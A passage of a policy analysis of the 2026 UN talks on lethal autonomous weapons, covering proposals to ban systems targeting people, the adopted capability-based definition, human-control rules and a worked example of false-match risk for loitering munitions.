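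Facial recognition makes the argument harder to make. Rosenzweig and Pacholska write in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* that some states already have drones equipped with it for finding targets. If a commander studies the evidence against one enemy general and sends a drone to find that face, a human has considered the person the drone will kill. The ICRC's clause would still ban the drone, because its target profile represents a person. The better reasons for banning it are practical. The software may mistake a similar-looking stranger for the general, or the general may have surrendered after the drone was sent.

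The argument from bias is that these weapons would misidentify some groups of people more than others. Article 36 compared them with American "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour seemed to fit a pattern associated with terrorism. People chose the targets of those strikes, but critics said that the categories they used put civilian men of "military age" at particular risk. Software could apply the same categories more widely. Automated Decision Research, citing a UN expert on disability rights, raises the concern that software might also mistake a disabled person's equipment for a weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) calls disproportionate harm to marginalised communities inevitable.

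Calling bias "inevitable" is too strong. Soldiers are biased too, and it is easier to test a program on ten thousand images than to test a platoon. But a test helps only if the images resemble the people the weapon will meet, and no army has a good set of images of, for example, wheelchair users fleeing a bombardment in a country where it has not yet fought. Every weapon that runs the same software will also have the same errors. Bias alone is a reason to require tests, and it supports a ban mainly because nobody has shown how an army could test for it adequately in wartime.

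### Policing and other uses outside war

The ICRC expects that weapons built to attack soldiers would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. In most situations police must follow human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so an officer has to judge what a particular person is doing at that moment. Software that recognised every soldier perfectly would not help, because police cannot lawfully target anyone just for belonging to a group. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* observes that humanitarian law would often not be the primary law governing autonomous weapons.

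A government could reply that it will keep the weapons for its army and forbid its police to use them. That might work in a country with strong courts, but it does nothing about exports or theft. A treaty would be less effective against improvised weapons, since ordinary security cameras already come with software that detects people. The treaty could still stop companies from mass-producing reliable anti-personnel drones.

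The ICRC's clause applies "in all circumstances", which suggests peacetime as well as war. But it refers to "lethal" autonomous weapons, so a border guard might argue that it doesn't cover a gun firing rubber bullets. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025) recommends dropping "lethal" in negotiations, because lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon.

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots argue that a ban would require little change to military practice if states adopted it soon. The ICRC wrote in 2025 that armies typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and Stop Killer Robots said in 2021 that a ban would not change what most militaries do. These assurances are becoming less convincing as armed forces acquire weapons that can attack autonomously. Heller (2023) reported that armed forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous attack mode in Libya,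 Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides in Ukraine had them. An army that already has such weapons has less to develop before it can use them to target people, though these reports do not show that any army has done so.

### Guards, gun crews and people inside vehicles

One objection to the ban is that some defensive systems may need to engage people. An army might want an automatic gun to protect a remote base at night, and the ICRC's clause has no exception for it. But the ban would not affect the guns that most need automation. A ship's gun may have only ten seconds to stop a missile, and its target profile represents the missile, not a person. An attacker running at five metres a second needs a minute to cover 300 metres, which usually gives a guard time to look at a screen and decide whether to fire. The objection is more serious when a hundred attackers come at once or the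 base has lost its communications. A state that accepted the ban would have to handle those cases with more guards, fences and remotely operated guns.

Stop Killer Robots' advisory note says that the ban would not necessarily cover weapons that target vehicles, because their profiles are "not specifically designed to target people". But a drone that destroys a tank kills its crew, who have no better chance to surrender than a soldier on foot. Article 36 accepts that many of its objections also apply to weapons that target objects, and says that a ban on targeting people would not be enough.

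The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects makes more sense as a matter of reliability than of dignity. A tank will still be a military vehicle after a drone has searched for an hour, and few civilian vehicles look like one, but a person can go from lawful target to protected in a moment. The distinction can therefore be defended as a way to prevent unlawful deaths, though people who mainly object to machines deciding who dies will find it arbitrary.

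Distinguishing between systems that target people and those that target objects also creates a way round the ban. A company could sell a drone with a target profile of a motorcycle, whose heat pattern includes the rider. The company would say that the drone targets vehicles, and a government could add that this was its main purpose. Article 36 noted that a German army paper of 2019 treated autonomous weapons "primarily intended" for use against objects as a separate category. That wording has the same weakness as the 1996 definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC's clause might cover the motorcycle drone if the rider's presence helps to trigger it. Limiting which objects armies may attack with autonomous weapons would close the loophole more securely.

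### Military objectives by nature

Under humanitarian law, an object is a military objective, and so a lawful target, only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A warship qualifies by its nature. A hill may qualify because of its location, a bridge because enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel because they are sleeping in it.

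The ICRC proposes to restrict the use of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to transport soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but not once it has gone back to carrying civilians. It looks the same to a sensor on both journeys, so an autonomous weapon launched during the first could destroy the bus during the second. The motorcycle drone would also be unlawful under this rule, because a motorcycle is not military by nature.

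The limit reduces the risk to civilians but does not remove it. The ICRC argues that a weapon designed to recognise a type of military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one designed to recognise soldiers' utility trucks may well hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. But some armies build ambulances on the same hulls as their armoured personnel carriers, and a tank may be parked beside a hospital. Commanders would still have to apply the ordinary rules on distinction and proportionality to every possible strike.

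The restriction would most disadvantage armies that fight irregular forces. A militia may move everything in pickup trucks and own hardly any equipment that is military by nature, so its enemy could make little use of autonomous weapons. The ICRC would presumably accept this, because mistakes are most likely in a war fought among civilian trucks. Pakistan's 2023 proposal contained the same restriction, so some governments are willing to accept this disadvantage too.

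In its 2025 paper, the ICRC recommended restricting both the design and the use of autonomous weapons in this way, but the clause it proposed in August 2026 covers only use. A company could therefore develop a weapon with the target profile of a city bus, and no army would break the rule until it used the weapon.

The campaigns support the limit but do not think it can replace a ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed a version of the limit in the chair's rolling text as an attempt to deal with anti-personnel systems, and asked states to add an explicit ban. It argued that a "combatant", unlike a tank, has no stable profile. There is also a legal reason to want both clauses. Additional Protocol I lists the four criteria only "in so far as objects are concerned", which implies that people can be military objectives too. If states adopted the ICRC's limit alone, a government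 might argue that a soldier in uniform is a military objective by nature.

### Leaving the ban for negotiations

Neither clause is in the September 2026 elements, and their supporters had mostly prepared for that. The ICRC called both additions indispensable to an eventual treaty, but considered the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations without them. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) said that extending the prohibitions to systems that target people "can wait for negotiations". Stop Killer Robots also wanted states to address the ban during negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* called the ban critical for protecting civilians but unlikely in the near term.

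Some governments support a ban on systems that target people. In 2023, Austria and Palestine proposed banning systems designed or used for this purpose, according to Automated Decision Research. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded that some participants asked for an explicit ban again in consultations before the March 2026 session. The campaigns reasonably chose to wait, since insisting on the ban in September could have lost them the whole text. But they will now have to persuade states to add it to a draft that others have already accepted, and the CCW's consensus rule will make that difficult.

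## The September 2026 definition: capability instead of design purpose

In the September 2026 text, the expert group agreed for the first time on which weapons the talks cover, though the ICRC and the campaigners did not get the ban they wanted on weapons that target people. The definition, in paragraph 25 of the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), depends on what a weapon can do. Several governments had wanted it to depend on what the weapon's makers designed it for.

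The paragraph serves as a definition for now, but delegates call it a "working characterization" because they expect to revisit it if they negotiate a treaty.

### The adopted wording

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, quotes the opening of the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the definition, a system of this kind consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

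Sub-paragraph (a) deals with weapons whose targets people have chosen in advance. Under (b), the definition still covers a weapon that can kill, even when an army uses it only to wound people or destroy objects. Sub-paragraph (c) lets states change the definition later.

| Disputed point | Earlier drafts | Chair's draft of 31 August 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Select and engage (May 2025); identify, select and engage (December 2025) | Identify, select and engage | Identify, select and engage |
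| Link between the parts | "integrated combination" (November 2024); "functionally integrated" (December 2025 and June 2026) | "operate together" | "operating together" |
| Killing | In a sub-paragraph only (December 2025) | "with lethal force" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Ability or purpose | "can" (December 2025 and June 2026) | "to" | "capable of" |

The paragraph was among the last things the group settled. On 3 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised report and asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because his team was still working on it, according to a United Nations transcript. The official adoption date is 4 September, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock, and Human Rights Watch reported that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

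### Identifying, selecting and engaging

Each verb in the list narrows the definition, because a weapon has to perform all three functions by itself. In an earlier version, identification was only one of the alternatives. Norway told the group that accepting identification as a requirement had been a big concession. Italy, by contrast, wanted the definition to cover only weapons that are autonomous in all three functions.

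In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argues against adding "identify" to "select" and "engage" in the definition. People always do part of the identification, since somebody has to build the target profile and decide how close a match must be. A government could therefore claim that a human, not the weapon, had identified the target. Sari would have gone back to the May 2025 draft, which mentioned only selecting and engaging, and would have treated identification as part of selection. That would have been tidier, but the government's argument should fail anyway, because under sub-paragraph (a) writing a target profile does not take a weapon outside the definition.

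South Africa wanted the definition to refer to weapons that can "positively" identify a target, to add some certainty. Norway agreed that weapons should be able to do this, but pointed out that the change would exclude weapons that cannot, which are more worrying. The group did not adopt the word.

### Parts that operate together

A modern weapon may consist of a radar, a computer in a truck and a launcher several kilometres away. Russia and Mexico wanted the definition to cover such a system as well as a single drone, and Mexico thought the phrase "functionally integrated" achieved this. Israel thought the phrase was too broad and might cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely uses. The United States wanted the text to make clear that the system as a whole, not each component, finds and attacks the target.

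The chair replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he thought had the same meaning and would cause fewer problems in translation. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. A missile battery can fire without a forecast from the army's weather station, so the station is not functionally integrated with the battery, but the two could be said to operate together. In a large network, the sensor that finds the target may also change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance. Sari worries that governments might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

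This worry is a little overstated, because paragraph 25 describes the combination as a whole, and a weather station does not become an autonomous weapon by being part of it. But an army with such a network does have a practical problem, because connecting a new sensor and new targeting software to an old launcher may allow the combination to attack without an operator, even though the launcher itself is unchanged.

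### The word "lethal"

The talks have had "lethal" in their title for years, but delegations have not agreed on what it means. In September 2025, the chair proposed explaining it as the capacity to kill a person. Reaching Critical Will reported that later versions that week dropped the explanation and kept only the statement that a weapon is still covered when its use kills nobody.

On 31 August 2026, the United States, India, Israel and South Korea asked for the words "with lethal force" in the opening of the paragraph. Russia preferred a reference to causing a person's death, because it thought a definition that covered attacks on infrastructure alone would exceed the group's mandate. Norway replied that if a death were part of the definition, nobody would know whether a weapon was covered until it had fired (United Nations, 2026, transcript of the morning meeting).

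The chair put "with lethal force" into a new draft that afternoon. Panama asked whether a weapon that tore off a civilian's leg would then fall outside the definition. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland simply "force", which the United States was willing to consider. Pakistan could accept "lethal force" only if it described the kind of force a weapon can apply, regardless of what happened in a particular attack.

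The words the group adopted, "in a way that results in loss of life", are closer to Russia's request than to any of these compromises. Read alone, they are open to Norway's objection. The chair addressed this before adoption by stating, according to a United Nations transcript, that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of the attack, so a weapon has to be able to kill but need not have killed anyone.

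On this reading, "lethal" excludes very little. A jammer or a drone that throws nets would fall outside the definition, but the radar hunter is covered because its warhead can kill the radar's crew. A ship's gun that can fire only at incoming missiles is harder to classify. Nobody is on board a missile, so a navy could argue that the gun cannot engage its target in a way that results in loss of life. Another government could reply that the gun's shells might kill people where they land.

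### "Designed to" or "capable of"

China, India and Israel wanted the definition to refer to what a weapon is designed to do. India and Israel wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". This would have limited the definition to weapons designed to find and attack targets without a person. China wanted the definition to cover only weapons designed to kill people.

Israel argued that a weapon's design shows its intended use, which is crucial for defining and reviewing the weapon. It added that governments already know design-based wording from the CCW's protocols. India said that "designed to" would be more appropriate, though it would not insist on it. It distinguished the phrase from "primarily designed to", which appears in the protocol on incendiary weapons and has caused disagreement. The distinction is fair, but the drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty removed "primarily" and their governments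 went on arguing about "designed".

In the morning, China proposed describing these weapons as both designed to kill people and capable of doing so. By the afternoon, its proposal referred to systems designed *primarily* to cause death, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that meeting. China's delegate gave the example of an autonomous device that marks or lights up targets on a battlefield. In extreme circumstances, the device might hit and kill someone, so a definition based only on capability could cover it.

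Excluding flares is reasonable, since nobody in Geneva is trying to regulate them. The definition would probably leave them out anyway, because a device that only lights up a target does not engage it. China's wording would also have excluded far more than flares. Engineers design a tank-hunting munition primarily to destroy tanks and a radar hunter primarily to destroy radars, even though both kill the people inside or nearby. Norway objected that a reference to design intent would in effect limit the definition to anti-personnel weapons. It added that intent is hard to prove, since most weapons are designed to produce some physical effect that armies can use for different purposes.

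Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a weapon can do to its stated purpose. Mexico also opposed the phrase, and Ireland called it a loophole that would narrow the definition further. The definition could then exclude the supervised gun discussed earlier, which has an automatic mode for emergencies.

Ireland also noticed a smaller problem in the chair's draft of that afternoon, which had dropped the word "can" and referred to components that "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland feared that readers would take this as a reference to design and intent. India then welcomed the same phrase as a bridge between "designed to" and "can", which suggests that Ireland was right to worry. Russia, Britain, Pakistan and the United States all asked for "can" to return. The American request was consistent with the draft articles of the United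 States and its partners, which had used "can" in the definition and "designed to" in the prohibitions.

The chair did not favour wording based on design purpose. He told China's delegate that armies often use weapons in ways their designers did not intend, and gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun of the Second World War, which proved extremely effective against tanks. A definition based on the designers' purpose would have misclassified that gun.

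On 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair read into the record an understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to use such criteria and had not adopted them. The chair then asked whether any delegation wished to speak, and only Türkiye did. It began by saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25, but later said that it regarded the definition as descriptive and open to revision.

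Silence of this kind has not always bound governments, as the dispute over sensitive anti-vehicle mines showed. The chair's understanding has stronger support because the adopted text contains the words "capable of", whereas the mine treaty contains "designed". A government that wants to restore design purpose to the definition will probably have to propose an amendment.

### Targets that people have already chosen

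A definition based on capability alone might cover many weapons that few people regard as autonomous. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot has chosen. Sub-paragraph (a) is meant to separate such cases from weapons that select their own targets. A weapon falls outside the definition if people determine the specific target or "specific group of targets" when planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack. Programming the weapon with a set of potential targets or their characteristics is not enough to exclude it.

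Sari defends this dividing line by appealing to the duty to verify targets, which requires attackers to check that the particular object they are about to strike is a military objective. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help much if the object in front of the sensor is an ice-cream van. A person who has chosen the object can finish checking it before launch, but if the weapon will choose, the last part of the check can only happen inside the weapon, after launch.

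The word "group" nearly undermined the distinction because, as Pakistan pointed out, armies usually describe groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" were a specific group, a munition that searched the district for tanks would fall outside the definition, and so would most of the weapons that had led governments to start the talks. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" instead, and Norway, Austria, Switzerland and Bangladesh agreed. Mexico wanted to delete the reference to groups.

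The chair deliberately kept his own word order because he thought a "group of specific targets" would mean that people had chosen every target individually, which would make the word "group" unnecessary. His version leaves room for weapons such as the American ATACMS missile described by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The missile was designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentration of armoured vehicles. An operator chose the group, and each submunition then selected a vehicle within it. American policy already classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

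The chair's understanding of 4 September largely met Pakistan's concern. Under it, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A category or class of targets does not count if the system decides which of its members to attack. The tank company parked in a certain wood is therefore a specific group, but "all the tanks in the district" is not. "Every truck that crosses this bridge tonight" looks more like a category, because nobody has seen the trucks yet.

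Brazil and Ireland worried instead that a person's choice of target could become outdated. Suppose a crew finds an enemy command vehicle under a shelter and sends a munition to circle nearby until the vehicle comes out. It comes out six hours later, but the soldiers have abandoned it and a family is using it to flee. Because the crew determined the specific target, the munition could fall outside the definition. Brazil accepted that the definition should exclude ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, which fly for a short time and whose operators know roughly what they will find, but argued that a munition able to circle for hours or days raises the same problems as one that chooses its own target. Ireland added that the operators' assessment becomes less reliable with distance as well as time.

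Brazil proposed that operators also have to determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. The chair's draft of 31 August adopted a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement", which Pakistan thought was the most important improvement in the text. Singapore objected that nobody can know exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Türkiye complained that the addition would bring fire-and-forget weapons and loitering munitions into the definition. Britain suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", which Brazil also preferred, and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

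These objections are convincing against "moment" but much less so against "circumstances", which a crew could satisfy by setting a short time limit and calling off the attack if the vehicle drove into a town. India wanted to deal with timing in the rules on use, but those rules cover lethal autonomous weapon systems and would not apply to a munition that the definition excludes. France gave the better answer that humanitarian law still governs every weapon outside the definition, so the crew would have to take precautions anyway. However, no new rule would limit how long they could rely on what they had seen six hours earlier.

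When the chair explained the exclusion on 4 September, he said who must determine the targets but not how recently they must have done so. On that explanation alone, the munition waiting for the command vehicle could remain outside the definition.

### How the definition applies to particular weapons

The definition does not cover a fire-and-forget missile that a pilot locks on to a particular enemy aircraft, because the pilot has determined the specific target. It does cover a missile that a ship's crew launches towards a stretch of sea to attack whichever vessel matches a stored image, because the crew has chosen only a category of target.

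A missile-defence battery has to react within seconds, so its crew may switch it to an automatic mode. They set the speeds and courses that count as a threat, and the software selects objects that match and fires at them. Because these settings only describe potential targets, they do not exclude the battery from the definition. The battery is also able to kill if it can hit a crewed aircraft. In manual mode, however, an operator may choose each object individually, and then the exclusion seems to apply. The same battery could therefore fall inside or outside the definition depending on its mode, which is awkward for a rule that is supposed to depend on capability. It would make more sense to treat the battery as covered because it has an automatic mode, and to apply the rules on use when the crew turns that mode on.

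The Harpy, a loitering munition, clearly falls within the definition because, as Sari notes, its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. Loitering munitions that send video to an operator who picks out a particular vehicle fall outside it.

Whether the definition covers Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb depends on how its users configure it. The bomb can learn to recognise types of target, and users can set whether it may attack secondary targets. If they choose one launcher and allow nothing else, they have determined the specific target. If the bomb may look for another launcher when the first has gone, nobody has chosen which one it will then hit, so the definition should cover it.

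The last case is a small drone that an operator flies by video until the enemy jams its radio. The operator has already marked a truck on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last kilometre. The drone is outside the definition as long as it can only follow the marked truck. If the truck disappears behind trees and the software abandons the attack, the drone is still outside. If the software instead looks for the nearest similar truck and attacks that one, it has selected a target without a person, and the drone falls within the definition. Two drones that look identical, and that the operator flies in the same way, could therefore be classified differently because of a few lines of code.

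### Ordinary defences and later changes

The most common complaint about a capability rule is that it covers weapons nobody is worried about. Czechia did not want the definition to automatically include air and missile defences or systems that protect armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets. China wanted to exclude weapons that have existed for a long time and that other rules already govern. India was concerned about civilian technology, since many components of an autonomous weapon have peaceful uses.

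Pakistan gave the main answer to these objections, saying that the paragraph describes the weapons under discussion and does not prohibit or permit anything. Chile and France made similar points. The prohibitions are in other paragraphs and concern weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, so they are unlikely to apply to a ship's gun that reliably shoots down missiles, even if the definition includes it. Its owners might have to accept some conditions on how they use it, but they probably meet most of them already.

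Norway also argued that negotiators can write exceptions once they know what the rules will require, but will find it hard to bring back a weapon they left out at the start. This is probably right in a forum that works by consensus, because any government that benefits from a gap can refuse to close it. The argument applies equally to the exclusion for chosen targets, and sub-paragraph (c) gives Brazil and Ireland the right to ask for a change but no means of getting one.

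Software makes it harder to say what a weapon is capable of. The airfield gun is an easy case because it can select and attack targets by itself and its bullets can kill. It therefore meets the definition even when its target profile matches only small drones. When the technician loads a profile that matches people, the gun becomes much more dangerous but its status does not change, so nobody has to decide whether loading a file counts as designing a new weapon.

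A software update can also bring a weapon within the definition. Suppose an army owns a thousand remotely piloted drones, and the supplier sends out an update that lets them search for vehicles without an operator. The drones would look the same, but they would now be autonomous weapons. A capability rule would cover them from that moment, whatever their makers originally intended, which is an advantage over a test based on design intent.

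It is less clear whether the drones would count as autonomous weapons before the update, because the chair's understanding does not address whether "capable" covers software that is not yet installed. If it covers anything that new software could make a drone do, nearly every armed drone with a camera and a decent processor is already an autonomous weapon. If it covers only what the installed software can do, the army can keep the update on a server until a war begins and truthfully tell inspectors that its drones need an operator. States could adopt a rule in between that counts any function the army already possesses and could switch on without further development, including one that is installed but locked. That rule would exclude the supplier's unfinished prototype and include the update on the server, although it could be enforced only if someone outside the army knew about the update.

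## The September 2026 rules on human control, applied to a loitering munition

The definition in paragraph 25 only establishes which weapons the talks cover. The rules for those weapons begin at paragraph 31 of the final report with a set of prohibitions, followed by a requirement of "control and human judgement" and measures for exercising it. The expert group rewrote much of this text in its last week. Delegates debated the chair's suggestions on Tuesday 1 September, he issued a full revision on the 3rd, and the group cut that again before adopting the report. These changes removed some paragraphs, so the measures that delegates called paragraph 38 on the Tuesday had become paragraph 36 by the Friday.

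| Subject | Rolling text of December 2025 | What happened in the final week |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgement" |
| Making and trading unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" from it | Chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Chain of command | A human assesses legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Chair split the measure in two; the group cut the reference to ethics |
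| Limits on the operation | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Chair's draft of 1 September omitted the number of engagements |
| Mission parameters | No "significant" change by the system without human intervention | Chair changed the test to "material" changes; Norway later regretted that the rule had gone |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | The United States asked for "to the extent feasible" |
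| Design and development | Rules "must be taken into account" at these stages | The group cut the reference |

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that meaningful human control guarantees that human judgement informs the decision to use lethal force "in a specific instance". On that view, somebody has to consider each attack. The chair's rolling text replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which lets the amount of control vary. Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2025 the chair asked delegates whether this term acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

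The Lieber Institute reported that in March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard under one of these names. By the last session, "context-appropriate" had also been dropped from the phrase, and context had its own paragraph. The chair then reversed the order of "judgement" and "control" in the remaining phrase, "human judgement and control". Campaigners noticed the change and held a side event that day on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", which UNODA lists among the week's meetings.

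In "human judgement and control", the word "human" describes both nouns, but in the new order, "control and human judgement", only the judgement is clearly human. Delegates argued about this change for much of 1 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Israel welcomed it because the old phrase suggested that a person had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. Britain argued that direct control by a person is only one of many ways armies control their weapons.

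Pakistan replied that only people can set a time limit or a target profile, and that the new phrase might let a reader think "a machine could control itself". Sri Lanka was concerned that if control became purely technical, it would be harder to hold commanders responsible in war crimes trials, which depend on what a commander knew and intended. Belgium reminded the others that "human judgement and control" was already a retreat from the meaningful human control it had originally wanted.

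The draft's next sentence largely addressed Pakistan's point by stating that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" probably matters more than the order of the nouns. The ICRC has not adopted the new vocabulary. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November Review Conference, called on states in its title to preserve "meaningful human control".

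### The prohibitions

Two of the prohibitions restate existing law. In the December GGE on LAWS text, states may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They also may not use one to attack civilians.

Paragraph 32 is more specific. As ICRC (2026) described the draft in August, it prohibits using these weapons where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This is the nearest the group came to banning weapons outside human control. Because the rule governs use, the same munition may be lawful to use over a desert but not over a town.

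Under the December text, states were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. He explained, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the new text did not mention transfers and diversion. The chair's difficulty is understandable, but the prohibitions no longer address a company that builds an unlawful weapon or an army that stores it.

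### An invented search for rocket launchers

In this invented example, an army launches a group of loitering munitions to find truck-mounted rocket launchers in an area of 100 square kilometres that also contains 50 civilian trucks. The munitions scan each civilian truck every ten minutes for four hours. In each scan, the software has a 0.2% chance of mistaking the truck for a launcher, in which case a munition attacks it without an operator's approval.

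The munitions scan each truck 24 times, which makes 1,200 scans. With a 0.002 chance of a false match per scan, the expected number of false matches is 2.4. If the army instead searches ten square kilometres containing five trucks for half an hour, the munitions make only 15 scans, and the expected number falls to 0.03. The software is the same in both missions, and its supplier could truthfully call it 99.8% accurate in either case.

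| Area and civilian trucks | Duration | Scans | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sq km, 50 trucks | 4 hours | 1,200 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 100 sq km, 50 trucks | 30 minutes | 150 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10 sq km, 5 trucks | 4 hours | 120 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 10 sq km, 5 trucks | 30 minutes | 15 | 0.03 | 3% |

The last column assumes that the scans are independent, meaning that an error in one scan does not change the chance of an error in another. The chance of at least one false match in *n* scans is then 1 − 0.998ⁿ. The expected numbers do not depend on this assumption, only on the average error rate.

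Real errors would probably not be independent, because a truck carrying long pipes still looks like a launcher ten minutes later. In the extreme case, one truck in 500 always matches and the others never do. The large mission would then have only about a 10% chance of hitting any truck. Shortening the mission would hardly reduce that chance, since the munitions would misidentify any such truck on the first scan. But an army needs to know what its software misidentifies as well as how often, because if a local building firm owned a fleet of pipe trucks, the munitions might attack all of them.

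### Chain of command and foreseeable effects

Under the first measure, armies operate these weapons within a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. For the large mission, an officer has to consider before launch whether hitting two or three civilian trucks would be excessive relative to the value of destroying a launcher. The officer also has to ask whether a weapon that makes such errors can distinguish civilian objects from military ones well enough to be used there at all.

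The United States wanted the assessment to cover the weapon's anticipated effects instead, including expected civilian deaths and damage. This seems an improvement, because an officer could assess "legal obligations" by asking a lawyer for a memo but would need something like the figure of 2.4 to assess the effects. China objected that the word "responsible" was subjective, but was willing to accept it. On 3 September, the chair put the chain of command in its own sub-paragraph and the rest of the measure in another.

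The draft of 1 September then required that the people responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of the operation. The ICRC defended this as a bare minimum, pointing out that it set no thresholds and did not oblige users to apply the limits. The American delegate thought "can" was too weak, because humanitarian law requires people to actually limit the effects. A crew whose munitions have a timer "can" limit the duration even if it sets the timer to the maximum. On this point the United States asked for a stronger text than the one most of its critics were defending.

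Neither version would specify which mission the army should fly. China found references to duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the types of target. In the example, the limits on duration (four hours) and area (100 square kilometres) account for the whole eightyfold reduction in risk.

However, an army could fly 80 of the small missions, covering each part of the area for the full four hours, and the expected number of false matches would again be 2.4. The shorter missions are safer because somebody can look again before each launch and cancel it if trucks have gathered. An army that launched all 80 on a fixed schedule would comply with the limits but gain almost no safety from them.

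### The number of engagements

The December text also mentioned limits on how many attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously. The chair left this out of his draft of 1 September, and Denmark welcomed the omission. Norway accepted that the word "scale" already covered such limits, but wanted the mention restored because it saw a limit on attacks before someone has to reauthorise the weapon as practical guidance. The ICRC and Nigeria also asked for this.

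Suppose the army caps the munitions at one attack, after which the crew must approve another. If there is no launcher in the area, the cap does not change the 91% chance of hitting a civilian truck, but it reduces the expected number of trucks hit from about 2.3 to 0.9. (The first figure is slightly below 2.4 because the munitions cannot hit a destroyed truck again.) The cap helps most when the army has misjudged the error rate. With the fleet of pipe trucks, it could limit the loss to one truck if the crew can see what they have hit before they approve the next attack.

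A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it can attack only once. The cap on the number of attacks therefore matters mainly for swarms and for weapons that can fire repeatedly, such as the airfield gun.

### Changes to the mission

The December text barred the weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters, including by learning during the operation, without human intervention. The September draft required a human to carry out or authorise such changes. The chair replaced "substantially" with "material" on 3 September to make the threshold clearer.

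In the example, the munitions might find nothing in the first hour and then accept weaker matches. If this raised the chance of a false match to 1% per scan, the 900 scans in the remaining three hours would produce nine expected false matches. The officer approved the launch on the basis of 2.4 expected false matches, so the mission would no longer be the one the officer approved.

Belgium noticed that "a human" could be someone at the manufacturer who approves whatever the software proposes, and wanted the rule to specify a person operating the system. Israel suggested forbidding only changes that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that software can lawfully update itself within limits people have already set. That is true, but Israel's wording would forbid only what is already illegal, and the crew could discover an unlawful change only after the attack.

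Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. That reading is reasonable, since a munition that swerves to avoid a missile is still on the same mission. But Norway's later regret suggests that the group removed or weakened the requirement for human authorisation at the end. This was a serious concession, because limits on time and area offer little protection if the software may extend them.

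### Deactivation and the recall link

The December text required that people be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy or disable itself. A munition without a radio could comply by destroying itself when its time ran out. The United States wanted to require deactivation only "to the extent feasible" and when the weapon no longer served its military purpose, wording it borrowed from the CCW's mine protocol. It also proposed a separate measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, again to the extent feasible.

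A recall link could greatly reduce mistaken attacks in the four-hour mission. Suppose the munitions send the crew a picture of every match and wait long enough for them to object. If the crew stop 80% of the false matches, the expected number of mistaken attacks falls from 2.4 to 0.48. If the enemy jams the link half the time, the expected number is 1.44. The 80% is a guess, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that supervisors can do much worse. The same link adds little in the small mission, where it reduces the expected number from 0.03 to 0.006.

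The link also lets the crew respond to new information. If a convoy of 30 civilian trucks enters the large area after two hours, the munitions will scan it 360 times before they finish, adding 0.72 expected false matches. Without a link, a crew that learns of the convoy cannot intervene.

### What the group cut

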